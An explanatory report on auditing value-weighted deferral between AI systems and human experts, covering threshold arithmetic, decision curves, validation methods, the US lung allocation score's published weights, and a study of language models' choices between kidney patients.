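# Auditing value-weighted deferral between AI and human experts in healthcare and government

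## What a value-weighted deferral policy is and what an audit of it checks

A deferral policy is a rule that determines which cases an artificial intelligence (AI) system decides and which it passes to a person. A hospital might let software clear scans that look plainly normal and send the rest to a radiologist. A benefits office might approve simple applications automatically and send the doubtful ones to a caseworker. Computer scientists call the study of such rules "learning to defer", and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the field to papers from 2018 and 2020 in which the system learned its predictions and its deferral policy together. Later work started with a finished model and learned only when to hand over a case, which is closer to the situation of a hospital that buys its software from a vendor.

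A deferral policy is value-weighted when the way it splits cases between the AI and human experts depends on how bad people judge each kind of error to be. The simplest version needs only one value weight, w, and treats a missed case as w times as bad as a false alarm. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as sending a healthy patient for a biopsy, w is 9. The right weight can't be determined from scans, so someone has to choose it, and others may reasonably disagree. An audit is a check by someone other than the builders, against stated criteria, of whether the policy does what its owners claim. Because the policy depends on a chosen weight, the audit has to cover more than accuracy. It also checks where the weight came from, whether the cut-offs in the software follow from it, and whether decisions improved on cases the builders had not already used.

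### Where values enter

Value judgments enter well before any case reaches a deferral rule. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* that clinical prediction models contain them. Their main example, the estimated glomerular filtration rate, involves no AI. It is a simple regression equation that doctors use to estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The result helps determine who can receive or donate a kidney and how to dose many drugs. People chose which patients' data went into the equation, set accuracy against the directly measured filtration rate as the target, and picked the cut-offs at which a result changes treatment.

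Until 2021, guidelines also recommended adjusting the result for race, recorded as Black or non-Black, because this made the equation more accurate. In 2020, major hospitals began to object, partly over delays in patients' eligibility for transplant. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race, to balance performance with equity.

This history is good evidence that accuracy was one goal among several and that people had picked it. It is weaker evidence that anyone could have expressed the competing considerations as a single weight w, and there are serious doubts about whether values fit on a numerical scale at all. But the scale does separate the probability of an outcome from the value people attach to it, as medical decision analysis has done since the 1950s. An auditor can check the model's probability p against what later happened, but needs a different kind of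 evidence for w, because it comes from people and no outcome can refute it.

### From a value weight to a threshold

Suppose the AI estimates a probability p that a patient has the condition. It can act (recall the patient, say, or start treatment) or do nothing. Acting is a mistake if the patient is healthy, which has probability 1 − p and costs 1. Doing nothing is a mistake if the patient is ill, which has probability p and costs w. Acting is therefore at least as good when

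1 − p ≤ pw, which rearranges to p ≥ 1/(1 + w).

The action threshold is 0.10 when the value weight w is 9, 0.33 when w is 2, and 0.5, the default in much software, when w is 1. Calculating the threshold from the weight assumes that the model's scores are calibrated, so among patients it scores at 0.08, about 8 in 100 should have the condition. If 15 in 100 have it, a threshold of 0.10 no longer reflects a value weight of 9.

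An auditor can also calculate the weight that a threshold t implies, which is w = (1 − t)/t. This is useful where nobody wrote the values down. *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes diagnostic tools whose thresholds are often set by programmers, and which show the doctor a recommendation without the probability or threshold behind it. Its example is a tool that recommends follow-up when the likelihood of cancer exceeds 80%. If that likelihood is a calibrated probability, the threshold implies w = 0.25, meaning that missing a cancer would be a quarter as bad as an unnecessary follow-up. Few patients would be likely to agree with that weighting. The 80% is only a journalist's example, but an auditor can quickly do the same calculation for thresholds in real software.

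### The deferral rule

Deferral adds a third option, and two more things to estimate: how often the person errs, and what the person's time costs. Take the person's sensitivity (the share of ill patients they catch) and specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear), and let c be the cost of their time on one case, in units of one false alarm. Then:

- The AI's expected weighted loss is pw if it does nothing and 1 − p if it acts. It takes the smaller.
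- The person's expected weighted loss is p × (1 − sensitivity) × w + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).
- The policy defers when the AI's loss is greater than the person's loss plus c.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that a rule of this form gives the lowest expected cost of any routing rule. Each case has two routes with known expected costs, so choosing the lower-cost route every time minimises the total. They do not present the comparison as new, and they state that the result requires calibrated probabilities and a reviewer whose chance of error does not depend on whether the patient is ill. The version with separate sensitivity and specificity relaxes the second condition but still assumes that the reviewer is equally good on easy and hard cases. Systems that learn to defer, including some in medical imaging, instead try to estimate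 the reviewer's errors case by case.

In this example, one patient has p = 0.08, the human expert has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and c = 0.2. Both value weights below put the action threshold above 0.08, so the AI alone would not act in either column.

| | w = 9 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action threshold, 1/(1 + w) | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| AI's expected loss | 0.08 × 9 = 0.72 | 0.08 × 2 = 0.16 |
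| Person's expected loss from misses | 0.08 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.072 | 0.08 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.016 |
| Person's expected loss from false alarms | 0.92 × 0.1 = 0.092 | 0.92 × 0.1 = 0.092 |
| Cost of the person's time | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total for deferring | 0.364 | 0.308 |
| Route | to the person | stays with the AI |

The patient, the prediction and the reviewer are the same in both columns. Only the value weight differs, which is why one hospital sends the patient to a doctor and the other does not.

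The two routes are equally good when 0.08w equals 0.008w + 0.292, which gives a break-even weight of w ≈ 4.06. This is often more useful to an auditor than w itself, because people who disagree about values may still be on the same side of it. Committee members whose weights range from 5 to 20 would all route this patient the same way. If their weights range from 2 to 9, they would disagree about the route, and somebody would have to settle it.

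A higher weight can lead to less deferral, as the example shows. Above w = 11.5, the action threshold falls below 0.08, so the AI deciding alone would recall the patient, at an expected loss of 0.92. The person still misses one ill patient in ten, and the loss from those misses grows as w rises. At w = 78.5, the two routes have equal expected loss for a second time. Above that, the harm from the person's misses outweighs the benefit of clearing healthy patients, so the policy gives the case back to the AI, which recalls everyone with this score.

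The cost c needs the same scrutiny. At w = 9, deferring is better for any c below 0.556, but at w = 2 it is better only when c is below 0.052. In practice c is rarely constant. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* treats the case where reviewers have limited capacity, so the cost of deferring depends on the queue. If a backlog raised c from 0.2 to 0.6, the patient with w = 9 would also stay with the AI, because the expected loss would be 0.764 with deferral and 0.72 without it. To reproduce the routing, an auditor therefore needs to know the length of the queue at the time of the decision, as well as the values and the prediction.

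The break-even method also works for a whole policy. Yu, Liu and Zhang tested theirs on predicting, from weather and flow data, whether a river was warm enough to harm salmon. They set the cost of a false alarm at three expert reviews and varied the cost of a missed warm day. When a miss cost 5 reviews, deferral was slightly worse than leaving everything to the model (0.275 against 0.268 per day). When a miss cost 10, deferral cost 19.2% less. The break-even is therefore between 5 and 10 reviews, which is a value weight (the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm) of about 1.7 to 3.3. Their main scenario uses a miss cost of 100, which they say is illustrative rather than measured, so a fishery that adopted the policy would have to estimate its own.

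### Checking the values and the threshold

A record that gives w = 9 without naming whose values it expresses omits the part most open to dispute. Yu, Healey and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy, short but within the normal range, whose doctor is considering growth hormone. The boy may think a possible 2 cm is worth two years of daily injections. His doctor may weigh the rare side effects against the likelihood of little or no gain, and the insurer and the drug maker may have different views again. All four could accept the same probability and still want different thresholds.

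The auditor then needs the elicitation, the procedure by which people stated or revealed their values. Yu and colleagues describe the usual methods in that medical review. On a rating scale, people score a health state between two extremes, such as death and perfect health. In a time trade-off, they say how many years in good health they would accept in place of a longer time in poor health. In a standard gamble, they choose between living in the poorer state for certain and a gamble with probability p of normal health and 1 − p of death, and the interviewer varies p until they have no preference. In a discrete choice experiment, they choose among options in a series of questions, and researchers infer their values from the pattern of choices. Answers under these methods can change with the wording of the questions, so the record should include it.

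Another reason to keep the raw answers is that small changes in them can greatly change the weight. The weight w is the benefit to an ill patient of having the illness caught, divided by the benefit to a healthy patient of being left alone. Suppose patients rate a cancer caught early at 0.80 and a missed one at 0.35, and rate good health at 1.00 without a needless biopsy and 0.95 with one. Then w = (0.80 − 0.35)/(1.00 − 0.95) = 9. If a differently worded question moves the biopsy rating from 0.95 to 0.98, a change well within what one would expect from wording, w becomes 22.5 and the action threshold drops from 0.10 to about 0.04. Readers can't see this sensitivity if the policy reports only w = 9.

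For a similar reason, the record should show how much patients disagree about the weight. If half of the patients hold w = 2 and half hold w = 9, the mean is 5.5, and the policy defers the patient in the worked example although half of those surveyed would have kept the case with the AI. Averages like this are common because asking every patient is slow and surveying a population is more practical. The weight could instead vary by patient. In a proposal described by Stanford HAI, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and her co-authors would give patients a short survey before the examination and have the doctor set a threshold for each of them. Patient focus groups at Stanford and Washington University preferred variants of this to systems that left the doctor out. Individual weights respect each patient's values better than a mean does, but they make auditing harder because every decision has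 its own weight to store and check.

The threshold is the easiest of the three to check because much of the work is arithmetic. If a hospital board approved w = 9 and the software acts at 0.30, either someone adjusted the threshold to correct for badly calibrated scores, or the software is not applying that weight. The auditor should find a document that derives the threshold from the weight, the name of the person or body that approved it, and the date of every change, since thresholds drift for reasons unrelated to values, such as a staff shortage.

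Some methods of choosing the cut-off for deferral don't involve values. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ones. Developers can search for the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy on a validation set, which amounts to w = 1 because accuracy counts every error equally. They can also fix the share of cases that the AI must handle and set the cut-off at the matching percentile. The implied weight then changes whenever the mix of cases changes, without anyone deciding to change it.

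### Evidence of improvement

A policy improves decisions if its weighted loss is lower than that of whatever it replaced. One necessary comparison is with people working alone, because AI involvement can make experts worse. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) cites a survey that found 56 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in which people with AI assistance did worse than they could have done unaided. Those papers study AI that advises a human decision-maker, but the warning also applies to policies that route whole cases. A hospital that compares its deferral policy only with the AI will not notice if its doctors did better before either was introduced. The paper also counts the expert's time as a loss, and notes that a reading by a second radiologist improves accuracy but is not widely used in the United States because of concern over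 cost.

An audit must also compare deferral with a fair version of the AI alone to tell whether the human reviews were worthwhile. In the river study by Yu and colleagues, deferral at the main cost setting had a 78.4% lower cost than the automatic system, which implies a daily cost of about 2.6 for the automatic system against 0.567 for deferral. But that automatic system acted at a probability of 0.5, as if misses and false alarms were equally bad. When the same model used a threshold that took the costs into account, its daily cost was 0.596 with no human review. Nearly the whole saving therefore came from moving the threshold, and deferral lowered the cost by only about another 5%. An old rule from the literature on rejecting uncertain cases, which defers where the model is least confident, did better than the new method, with a cost of 0.416. A model that used only the month also predicted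 warm water more accurately than the study's own model (94.1% against 92.7%). The study commendably reports all of these comparisons, but a vendor might well have reported only the 78.4% saving.

Deferral raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the AI *on the cases that the policy defers*, which the reviewer's average accuracy over all cases does not establish. For the river model, the break-even accuracy for reviewers was 93.05%. With simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time, the combined system scored 91.3%, below the model's own 92.7%, but with reviewers who were right 95% of the time it scored 93.6%. Real reviewers are less uniform than simulated ones, so an auditor would want their accuracy measured on deferred cases.

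What an auditor can measure depends on what the owner discloses. Palomba and colleagues distinguish two situations. If the system stores the AI's predictions even for deferred cases, an auditor with the true outcomes can compare the two and compute exactly what deferral changed in each case. If the owner withholds those predictions, the auditor can only compare cases just above the deferral cut-off with cases just below it, assuming they are otherwise alike. This estimates the effect of deferral near the cut-off, but not for the clear-cut cases further away. When the model already runs on every case, logging all its predictions takes almost no extra effort and makes a partial audit nearly complete. Outcomes can also be missing. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* that historical data usually show only what followed from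 the action somebody took. When this hides the outcomes of every case decided the other way, the problem is known as selective labels.

A third comparison is between the deferral policy and a model that also receives the expert's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni et al., 2025) describes a task in which the right answer depends on two facts, one visible only to the AI and the other only to the doctor. Each alone is right half the time. No routing rule can do better, because it sends each case to either the AI or the doctor, and both lack a fact. A model that also receives the doctor's fact gets every case right. The example is artificial, but emergency doctors do use information that a standard bleeding score omits, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners. Where that happens, a deferral policy may do better than both people alone and the AI alone and still be the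 wrong way to divide the work.

All of these comparisons should use out-of-sample evidence, meaning cases that were used neither to fit the model nor to choose the threshold. People often forget the second requirement. If a team tries twenty thresholds on its test data and reports the best one, the result is partly luck and tends to be worse on new cases. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 44,503 participants from 100 studies, treated them as the whole population, and drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes. In each sample they chose the cut-off that looked best and recorded its accuracy in that sample. This overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 participants and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. The median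 study in a review they cite had 194 participants, about 20 of them depressed.

Their study also contains a hidden value weight. Like most of the field, they defined the best cut-off as the one that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. In a population where about 10% have depression, that criterion makes one missed case count as much as roughly nine false alarms. This weight comes from the prevalence, though it may be sensible for depression screening. In a clinic where half the patients were depressed, the same criterion would imply a weight of 1.

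The weakest test that counts as evidence about new cases is a random held-out split, in which developers set aside part of their data at random and test the model on it. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, criticise even this, because a split wastes data when the dataset is small, shows almost nothing new when it is large, and lets developers repeat the split until they get a result they like. They prefer resampling, which fits and tests the model repeatedly on different portions of the same data. They also object to calling a model "validated" just because a validation study has been done. Pooling data from several hospitals does not make a random split a stronger test. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of tools for predicting difficult gallbladder surgery, classifies a random split of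 pooled multicentre data as internal validation.

Testing on a later period or another site is stronger, although methodologists disagree about how much. *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features* splits its data by date and places this method, temporal validation, between internal and external validation. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, classes temporal validation as a weak form. Collins and colleagues think it is rarely useful while a model is still in development, because the later data would be better used to develop the model. This objection matters little in an audit, which checks whether a finished model still works.

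A model can be much less accurate at a new site. The river model's error rate was 7.3% in later years at its home station, but ranged from 33.6% to 82.8% at ten other stations. The policy's safeguard flagged every day at those ten stations as unfamiliar and sent them all for review, which was safe but left no division of labour to evaluate.

In a prospective study, researchers fix the model, the threshold and the analysis in advance, then follow new cases as they arrive. This reveals problems that don't appear in stored data, such as reviewers changing their habits once they know that the AI has already cleared the easy cases. A prospective study cannot by itself separate the policy's effects from those of other changes during the same period. A randomised trial can, because it assigns the policy to cases, clinicians or sites at random. Palomba and colleagues call such trials the gold standard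 for average causal effects, though cost or ethics may rule them out. A trial that reports a single combined score still includes a value weighting. If the investigators publish misses, false alarms and hours of human time separately, readers with different values can recompute the result using their own weights.

### Showing results over a range of weights

Decision curve analysis is the standard way in medicine to present results when people disagree about w. For each threshold t it computes the net benefit of a model:

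net benefit = (true positives / n) − (t / (1 − t)) × (false positives / n),

where n is the number of patients. Since t/(1 − t) equals 1/w, the formula counts the ill patients whom the model catches and subtracts the false alarms at the exchange rate that the value weight sets. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and at w = 9 a policy catches 80 of them with 180 false alarms. Its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.18/9 = 0.06, the same as catching 6 ill patients in every 100 with no false alarms. Treating everybody gives 0.10 − 0.90/9 = 0, and treating nobody always gives 0. The analyst plots the model against those two baselines over a range of thresholds, and the model is useful where its curve lies above both.

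To put a deferral policy on the same plot, an auditor can also subtract the cost of human time, which is c/w multiplied by the share of cases deferred. The auditor can then add curves for people alone and for the AI alone. The weight at which two curves cross is a break-even weight. If every crossing lies far outside the range of patients' weights, choosing a policy doesn't require settling their disagreement. Decision curves, which Yu, Healey and colleagues mention as an alternative to eliciting values directly, can't always replace it. If the curves cross at w = 5 and patients' weights run from 2 to 9, the choice of policy depends on which weight is used, so someone still has to ask patients about their values.

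Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that decision curve analysis assumes calibrated scores, because it takes the threshold directly from the value weight. If a model is poorly calibrated, its curve falls below what it could achieve with recalibration, and they suggest plotting both curves to show the possible gain. They also show that net benefit ranks models correctly at any one threshold but can't be compared or averaged across thresholds without further assumptions. A vendor who reports the average height of a decision curve has therefore assumed an unstated distribution of value weights.

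### Who audits, and what they audit

Audits differ mainly in who carries them out and what records they can demand. Internal auditors belong to the same organisation but work separately from the system's builders. They can usually obtain everything, including the AI's predictions on deferred cases, but they answer to the management that bought or built the system. Regulatory auditors have legal powers to require records and check them against the law, which may or may not cover whether decisions got better. Journalists, academics, courts and the people affected carry out public audits using whatever the owner publishes or must disclose. They are the most independent but tend to see the least, often a threshold and a few summary figures. The backward formula is especially useful to them because they can recover the implied weight from a published threshold alone, provided the scores are calibrated.

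An auditor may examine one decision or the whole policy. For one decision, the auditor needs its record: the inputs, the score, the versions of the model and threshold in force, the route the case took and the final decision. The auditor can then re-run the case and check whether the policy was followed. Judging whether the policy is any good takes other evidence, because a single outcome reveals almost nothing about that. Suppose the AI handles 100 patients like the one in the worked example, at w = 2. It decides every case itself and takes no action, and about 8 of the patients turn out to be ill. Those 8 have a real grievance, even though each record will show that the software did exactly what its owners approved. The misses add up to a weighted loss of 16, compared with 30.8 if a person had seen all 100 patients (1.6 for the person's own misses, 9.2 for false alarms and 20 for the person's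 time). If one of the 8 objects that a missed illness is far more than twice as bad as a false alarm, the answer has to come from the elicitation of the weight and from whoever approved setting it at 2, because the decision records don't show whether that weight is right.

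## Public weights for allocating donor organs in the United States

In the United States, an allocation score ranks patients waiting for a donor lung. It is not a deferral policy, because it doesn't transfer cases between an AI and a person. It belongs among these cases because the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national body that writes the rules for transplants, asked the public what values the score should reflect and then published the weights. An outsider can trace those values from survey answers to a patient's place on the list and see where they changed.

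### How a donor lung reaches a patient

When a deceased donor's lungs are suitable for transplant, OPTN's computer system produces a match run, a ranked list of the patients who could receive them. A regional organ procurement organisation must offer the lungs in the order of that list. Doctors at each patient's hospital decide whether to use the lungs, and if they decline, the offer moves to the next patient.

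Until March 2023, the list for each lung donor had 36 classifications, based on factors such as the patient's age, blood type and distance from the donor. Miller and Alcorn (2021) explain in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, the briefing on which OPTN's board voted, that a patient 251 nautical miles away could not move ahead of one 249 miles away, even if they needed a transplant far more urgently, because the boundary lay at 250.

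"Continuous distribution" replaced the boundaries with a composite allocation score out of 100. Each patient gets a rating on every attribute, such as urgency or height, and the score is a weighted sum:

score = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + W₉R₉,

where R is the patient's rating from 0 to 100 and W is the attribute's share of the total. A patient with a rating of 75.608 for urgency, which had a weight of 25%, received 18.902 points for it.

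The rating scales contain value judgments too. The urgency scale is a steep curve, so a patient predicted to live 10 days of the next year without a transplant gets 22.8 of the 25 points, and one predicted to live 300 days gets 0.8. The lung committee chose a curve because it regarded urgency as a matter of equity, since a patient with four days left who loses one day loses a quarter of their remaining chances. It chose a straight line for survival after transplant because it considered each extra day of life equally valuable.

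### Turning paired comparisons into weights

To find out what people valued, OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from paired comparisons. In its standard form, participants compare two attributes at a time, saying which matters more and by how much, usually on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. Suppose someone says that priority for children matters three times as much as blood type and six times as much as distance, and that blood type matters twice as much as distance. These answers fit the ratio 6:2:1, which gives weights of 67%, 22% and 11%.

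Real answers are seldom this consistent. If the same person had said that blood type matters four times as much as distance, no set of weights would match all three answers. The method then calculates compromise weights by multiplying the three ratios for each attribute (counting 1 for the attribute against itself), taking the cube root, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The weights become 64%, 27% and 9%.

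OPTN advertised its exercise on its website, at regional meetings and through professional and patient groups, and 196 people volunteered, so the participants were not a random sample of patients or the public. Miller and Alcorn report that participants gave most priority to children, survival after transplant, survival on the waiting list, and biological traits that make a patient hard to match. Efficiency and priority for past living donors generally ranked lower, except among respondents from organ procurement organisations, who do the logistical work. An average over all 196 therefore depends on how many people from each group responded.

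OPTN also commissioned an analysis of the weights implicit in the old rules, which is much like inferring a value weight from a threshold. For adult donors, proximity accounted for 81% of priority, medical priority for 10%, blood type for 5% and age for 4%. Nobody had examined the old system this way before, and its implicit weights differed greatly from the participants' answers.

The briefing describes two simulated scenarios as closest to the participants' preferences, and both give biology 17%, but a few lines later it reports that participants gave biology about 40%. These figures can't both be the overall result, so an auditor would have to check the raw answers to find out which is right.

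### How the committee changed the weights

The table compares three sets of weights, in percent. The first is the scenario the committee simulated to reflect the exercise, the second is the set the board adopted, and the third comes from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2026.

| | Scenario based on the exercise | In force from March 2023 | In force from May 2026 |
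|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | 21 | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after transplant | 21 | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biology (blood type, antibodies, height) | 17 | 15 | 14.17 |
| Under 18 | 31 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Past living donor | 4 | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | 6 | 10 | 15 |

The largest departure in 2023 was the cut in children's priority from 31% to 20%. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had found no further gain from raising that priority above 30%, which explains a cut to 30% but not to 20%. The committee simulated ten scenarios, but none isolates the effect of the cut, because all six in the second round gave children 20%.

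The committee did follow the exercise in giving equal weight to survival before and after transplant. The previous score had given waiting-list survival twice the weight. In the second round of simulations, with efficiency weighted at 10% in both cases, there were 231 deaths on the waiting list under the 2:1 ratio and 260 under equal weights. The share of recipients who died within two years was nearly the same (23.7% and 23.4%). Equal weighting may still be right, since the committee had extended the outcome measure to five years after transplant, partly because participants had complained that one year was too short. But readers can see from the simulations that the choice was expected to increase deaths on the waiting list.

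### A comparison that reverses

Consider a donor with blood type O, whose lungs patients of any blood type can accept. One patient has type O and is 800 nautical miles away. Another has type B and is 40 miles away. They are identical in every other respect, so only blood type and distance can separate them. OPTN's published formulas give these points for the two attributes:

| | Type O, 800 miles | Type B, 40 miles | Who is ahead |
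|---|---|---|---|
| Rules before May 2026 | 5.00 + 7.69 = 12.69 | 2.24 + 9.99 = 12.23 | Type O, by 0.5 |
| Efficiency weight raised to 15%, old distance scales | 4.72 + 11.53 = 16.25 | 2.11 + 14.98 = 17.10 | Type B, by 0.8 |
| Rules since May 2026 | 4.72 + 6.75 = 11.47 | 2.11 + 14.76 = 16.87 | Type B, by 5.4 |

The middle row is hypothetical and shows that the change in weight is enough to reverse the order. With the old distance scales, the first offer switches from the type O patient to the type B patient when the weight for efficiency rises above about 11.8%.

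The actual reform also replaced the distance scales, which affected these two patients more than the change in weight did. The nearer patient's advantage on distance grew from 2.3 points to 8.0, or about three and a half times the original, although the weight rose only by half. On the new scale, the type B patient would be ahead even if the weight on efficiency had stayed at 10%. Someone who compared only the published percentages would miss most of this change.

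### What monitoring found

In simulations, the 2023 score increased transplants for patients with type O blood, according to OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023). These patients are hard to match because they can accept lungs only from type O donors, while everyone else can accept type O lungs as well. But their actual transplants fell from 308 in the three months before the score took effect to 276 in the three months after, according to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*. The six-month count fell from 646 to 601, even though lung transplants overall increased.

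In July 2023 OPTN traced the wrong prediction to the simulation, which had not screened out incompatible blood types. Simulated type O patients could apparently receive lungs that were incompatible with their blood type. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* reports that the live system did screen correctly. It ranked patients as the board had approved, but the board had relied on a faulty forecast when it approved the ranking.

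The board adopted a correction on 22 September 2023, and it took effect five days later. Blood type still made up 5% of the score, but a new rating scale within that 5% gave more weight to hard-to-match blood types. Transplants for type O patients rose in the following three months.

Estimates of the harm differ widely. OPTN calculated that type O patients had received about 35 fewer transplants than expected in the first three months, and its six-month report did not raise the figure. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that a University of Colorado team put the loss at 138 transplants. Both estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the error.

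Publishing the weights made the fault only a little easier to trace. The weights had been public since 2021, but nobody caught the error before launch, and a check of individual records would have found every score correct. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS, 2023), which administered the system, says that the three-month monitoring report revealed the drop, which did not match the simulations. Comparing actual transplants for each blood type with a public prediction exposed the fault. The published structure probably helped more with the repair, because blood type had its own line in the formula and the board could change that line alone.

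Breaking the results down by group was essential because the overall figures for distance and transplant rate gave no reason to suspect that type O patients were losing out. The simulation had forecast a median distance of 353 nautical miles between donor and recipient, and OPTN's *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy* gives exactly that figure. The simulation had also forecast a fall of about 10% in the transplant rate, but after a year OPTN announced a 16% rise.

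### The weights since 2026

In October 2025, the federal agency that oversees OPTN documented a rise in lungs going to patients outside the order of the list, which correlated with the 2023 policy. The board responded in November with the latest change, an emergency action that raised the weight on efficiency to 15%. It hoped that shorter journeys would make the list easier to follow. The change was not based on a new survey of values. The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026, before public comment, and lapse after twelve months unless the board makes them permanent.

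Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* says that the board acted against the unanimous opposition of its own lung committee. Two directors of the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, commenting on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, fear that older patients with scarred lungs will lose offers, because many of them depend on distant donors. The six-month monitoring gives some support to the concern about distance, since it found that lungs travelled farthest for the most urgent patients. The 2021 simulations also give a rough estimate of the change's effects. With equal survival weights, raising the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% shortened the median distance from 353 to 283 miles and raised waiting-list deaths from 260 to 269. But those simulations contained the blood type fault and used the old distance scales, so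 they can't reliably predict the effects of the present rules.

The efficiency weight now in force is two and a half times the 6% in the scenario based on 196 volunteers' answers, so calling the current weights "the public's values" would be inaccurate. The board gave a reason for the change, and efficiency may deserve more weight than the volunteers gave it.

Unlike lungs, kidneys had no adopted allocation weights to audit when OPTN published *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025). The document describes a project in progress and states that it is not a proposed policy change. The kidney committee was still working on simulations, on how to avoid wasting usable kidneys, and on a definition of "hard to place" kidneys.

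### Can survey answers support numerical weights?

A more basic objection is that percentages may not be able to express people's values. Sengupta and Panda (2026), in *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It*, argue that many medical judgments are ordinal. A patient can say that avoiding a stroke matters more than avoiding a daily pill, but "three times more" may have no stable meaning. If only the order is meaningful, any numbers that preserve it are equally good, and calculations that depend on the differences between those numbers are unjustified.

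People could agree on the order of the five goals and still not know which of the two lung patients should get the lungs. If efficiency's weight rose from 10% to 13% and the other weights shrank in proportion, the order would stay the same, with biology, at 14.5%, still ahead of efficiency. But on the old distance scales, the type B patient would overtake the type O patient.

Sengupta and Panda add that noise enters at each step between what patients value and what is recorded. Patients may misjudge their own preferences, clinicians may misread them, and forms record them crudely. When this noise is larger than the gap between two options, a small error can reverse the choice. Sengupta and Panda prefer rules that compare options on a few criteria in a fixed order, or that select the option that holds up best under uncertainty.

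People can state a ratio without having one in mind, so the objection still applies even though participants in the analytic hierarchy process give ratios and not just a ranking. It is also unclear what participants were weighing when they rated "efficiency". The difference between 40 and 800 miles was worth 23% of the efficiency points under the old distance scales and is worth 53% under the new one, so the same rating would have quite different consequences for patients.

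Giving up weights also has problems. The old lung system, with its boundary at 250 miles, was close to a rule that compares patients on one criterion before looking at the next. It needed no survey of weights, but in practice it gave proximity 81% of the priority. Someone has to get the first offer, so any complete ranking makes trade-offs between distance and urgency, whether or not anyone writes them down. Sengupta and Panda write mainly about bedside decisions, where a doctor can often wait or ask again, but allocating a donor lung leaves little time for either.

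A better reply is to check which conclusions hold when the weights change. All six second-round simulations produced between 231 and 280 waiting-list deaths, compared with 435 under the old rules. Across the six, the efficiency weight ranged from 10% to 20%, and the ratio of the two survival weights was either 1:1 or 2:1. So the case for replacing the old rules, at least for deaths on the waiting list, did not depend on choosing between weights of 25% and 22.5%. The choice among the new versions did depend on the weights. Valapour et al. report that the committee asked for further analysis of how different weights for urgency, survival and efficiency would affect patients. The committee also needed better evidence of what people wanted, because simulations can estimate the harm from each choice but not which harms people would accept.

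Dominance is the most secure rule for ranking individual patients. If one patient rates at least as high as another on every attribute, and higher on at least one, that patient should rank above the other under any positive weights. The rule uses only the order of the ratings, so the measurement objection does not apply to it, but it leaves many pairs undecided, including the two patients above.

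Minimax regret can decide between them by picking the option whose worst shortfall, over all the weights under consideration, is smallest. If the efficiency weight ranges from 5% to 15% on the old distance scales, putting the type O patient first falls short by at most 0.8 points, at 15%, while putting the type B patient first falls short by up to 1.8 points, at 5%, so the rule favours the type O patient. The objection still partly applies, because the rule relies on differences in points being meaningful and somebody has to choose the range. But people may find it easier to agree on a range than on a single number, and patients could see from a published range how firm their place on the list is.

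### Language models as a source of values

Surveys are slow, and 196 responses are not many. A language model could be asked instead, and *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such models agree with people. It used 14 choices between two hypothetical kidney patients, taken from an earlier study of human participants. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Nine of the choices varied one attribute at a time, and five required a trade-off. The researchers gave the full set 60 times to each model, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

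The models mostly shared the human preference for younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they disagreed about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents, against the human majority, and some models that favoured patients with more dependents stopped agreeing with people when the patients also differed in age or drinking. These attributes differ greatly from those in the lung score, which gives no points for sobriety or for having children, and Dickerson and colleagues say they were not evaluating real allocation policy.

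The models' answers also varied far less than people's. Across the 14 choices, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models in that comparison. This is partly a result of the design, which compares many people with one model answering repeatedly, and a single person asked 60 times might be consistent too. Using a model in place of a survey would still be a serious problem, because it would remove most of the spread of opinion needed to tell whether a break-even weight falls inside the range that people hold.

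In a separate test, the researchers added a third option, such as flipping a coin. People used it, but the models rarely did. Further training on a small number of human decisions brought the models' choices closer to people's and made them express indecision more often, though they still did not match the human pattern of uncertainty. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A tendency to pick a patient when people would rather flip a coin is dangerous in a system that is supposed to pass hard moral choices to a person, because the cases it should hand over would look settled.

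## Military triage: matching an AI's values to a medic's before delegating

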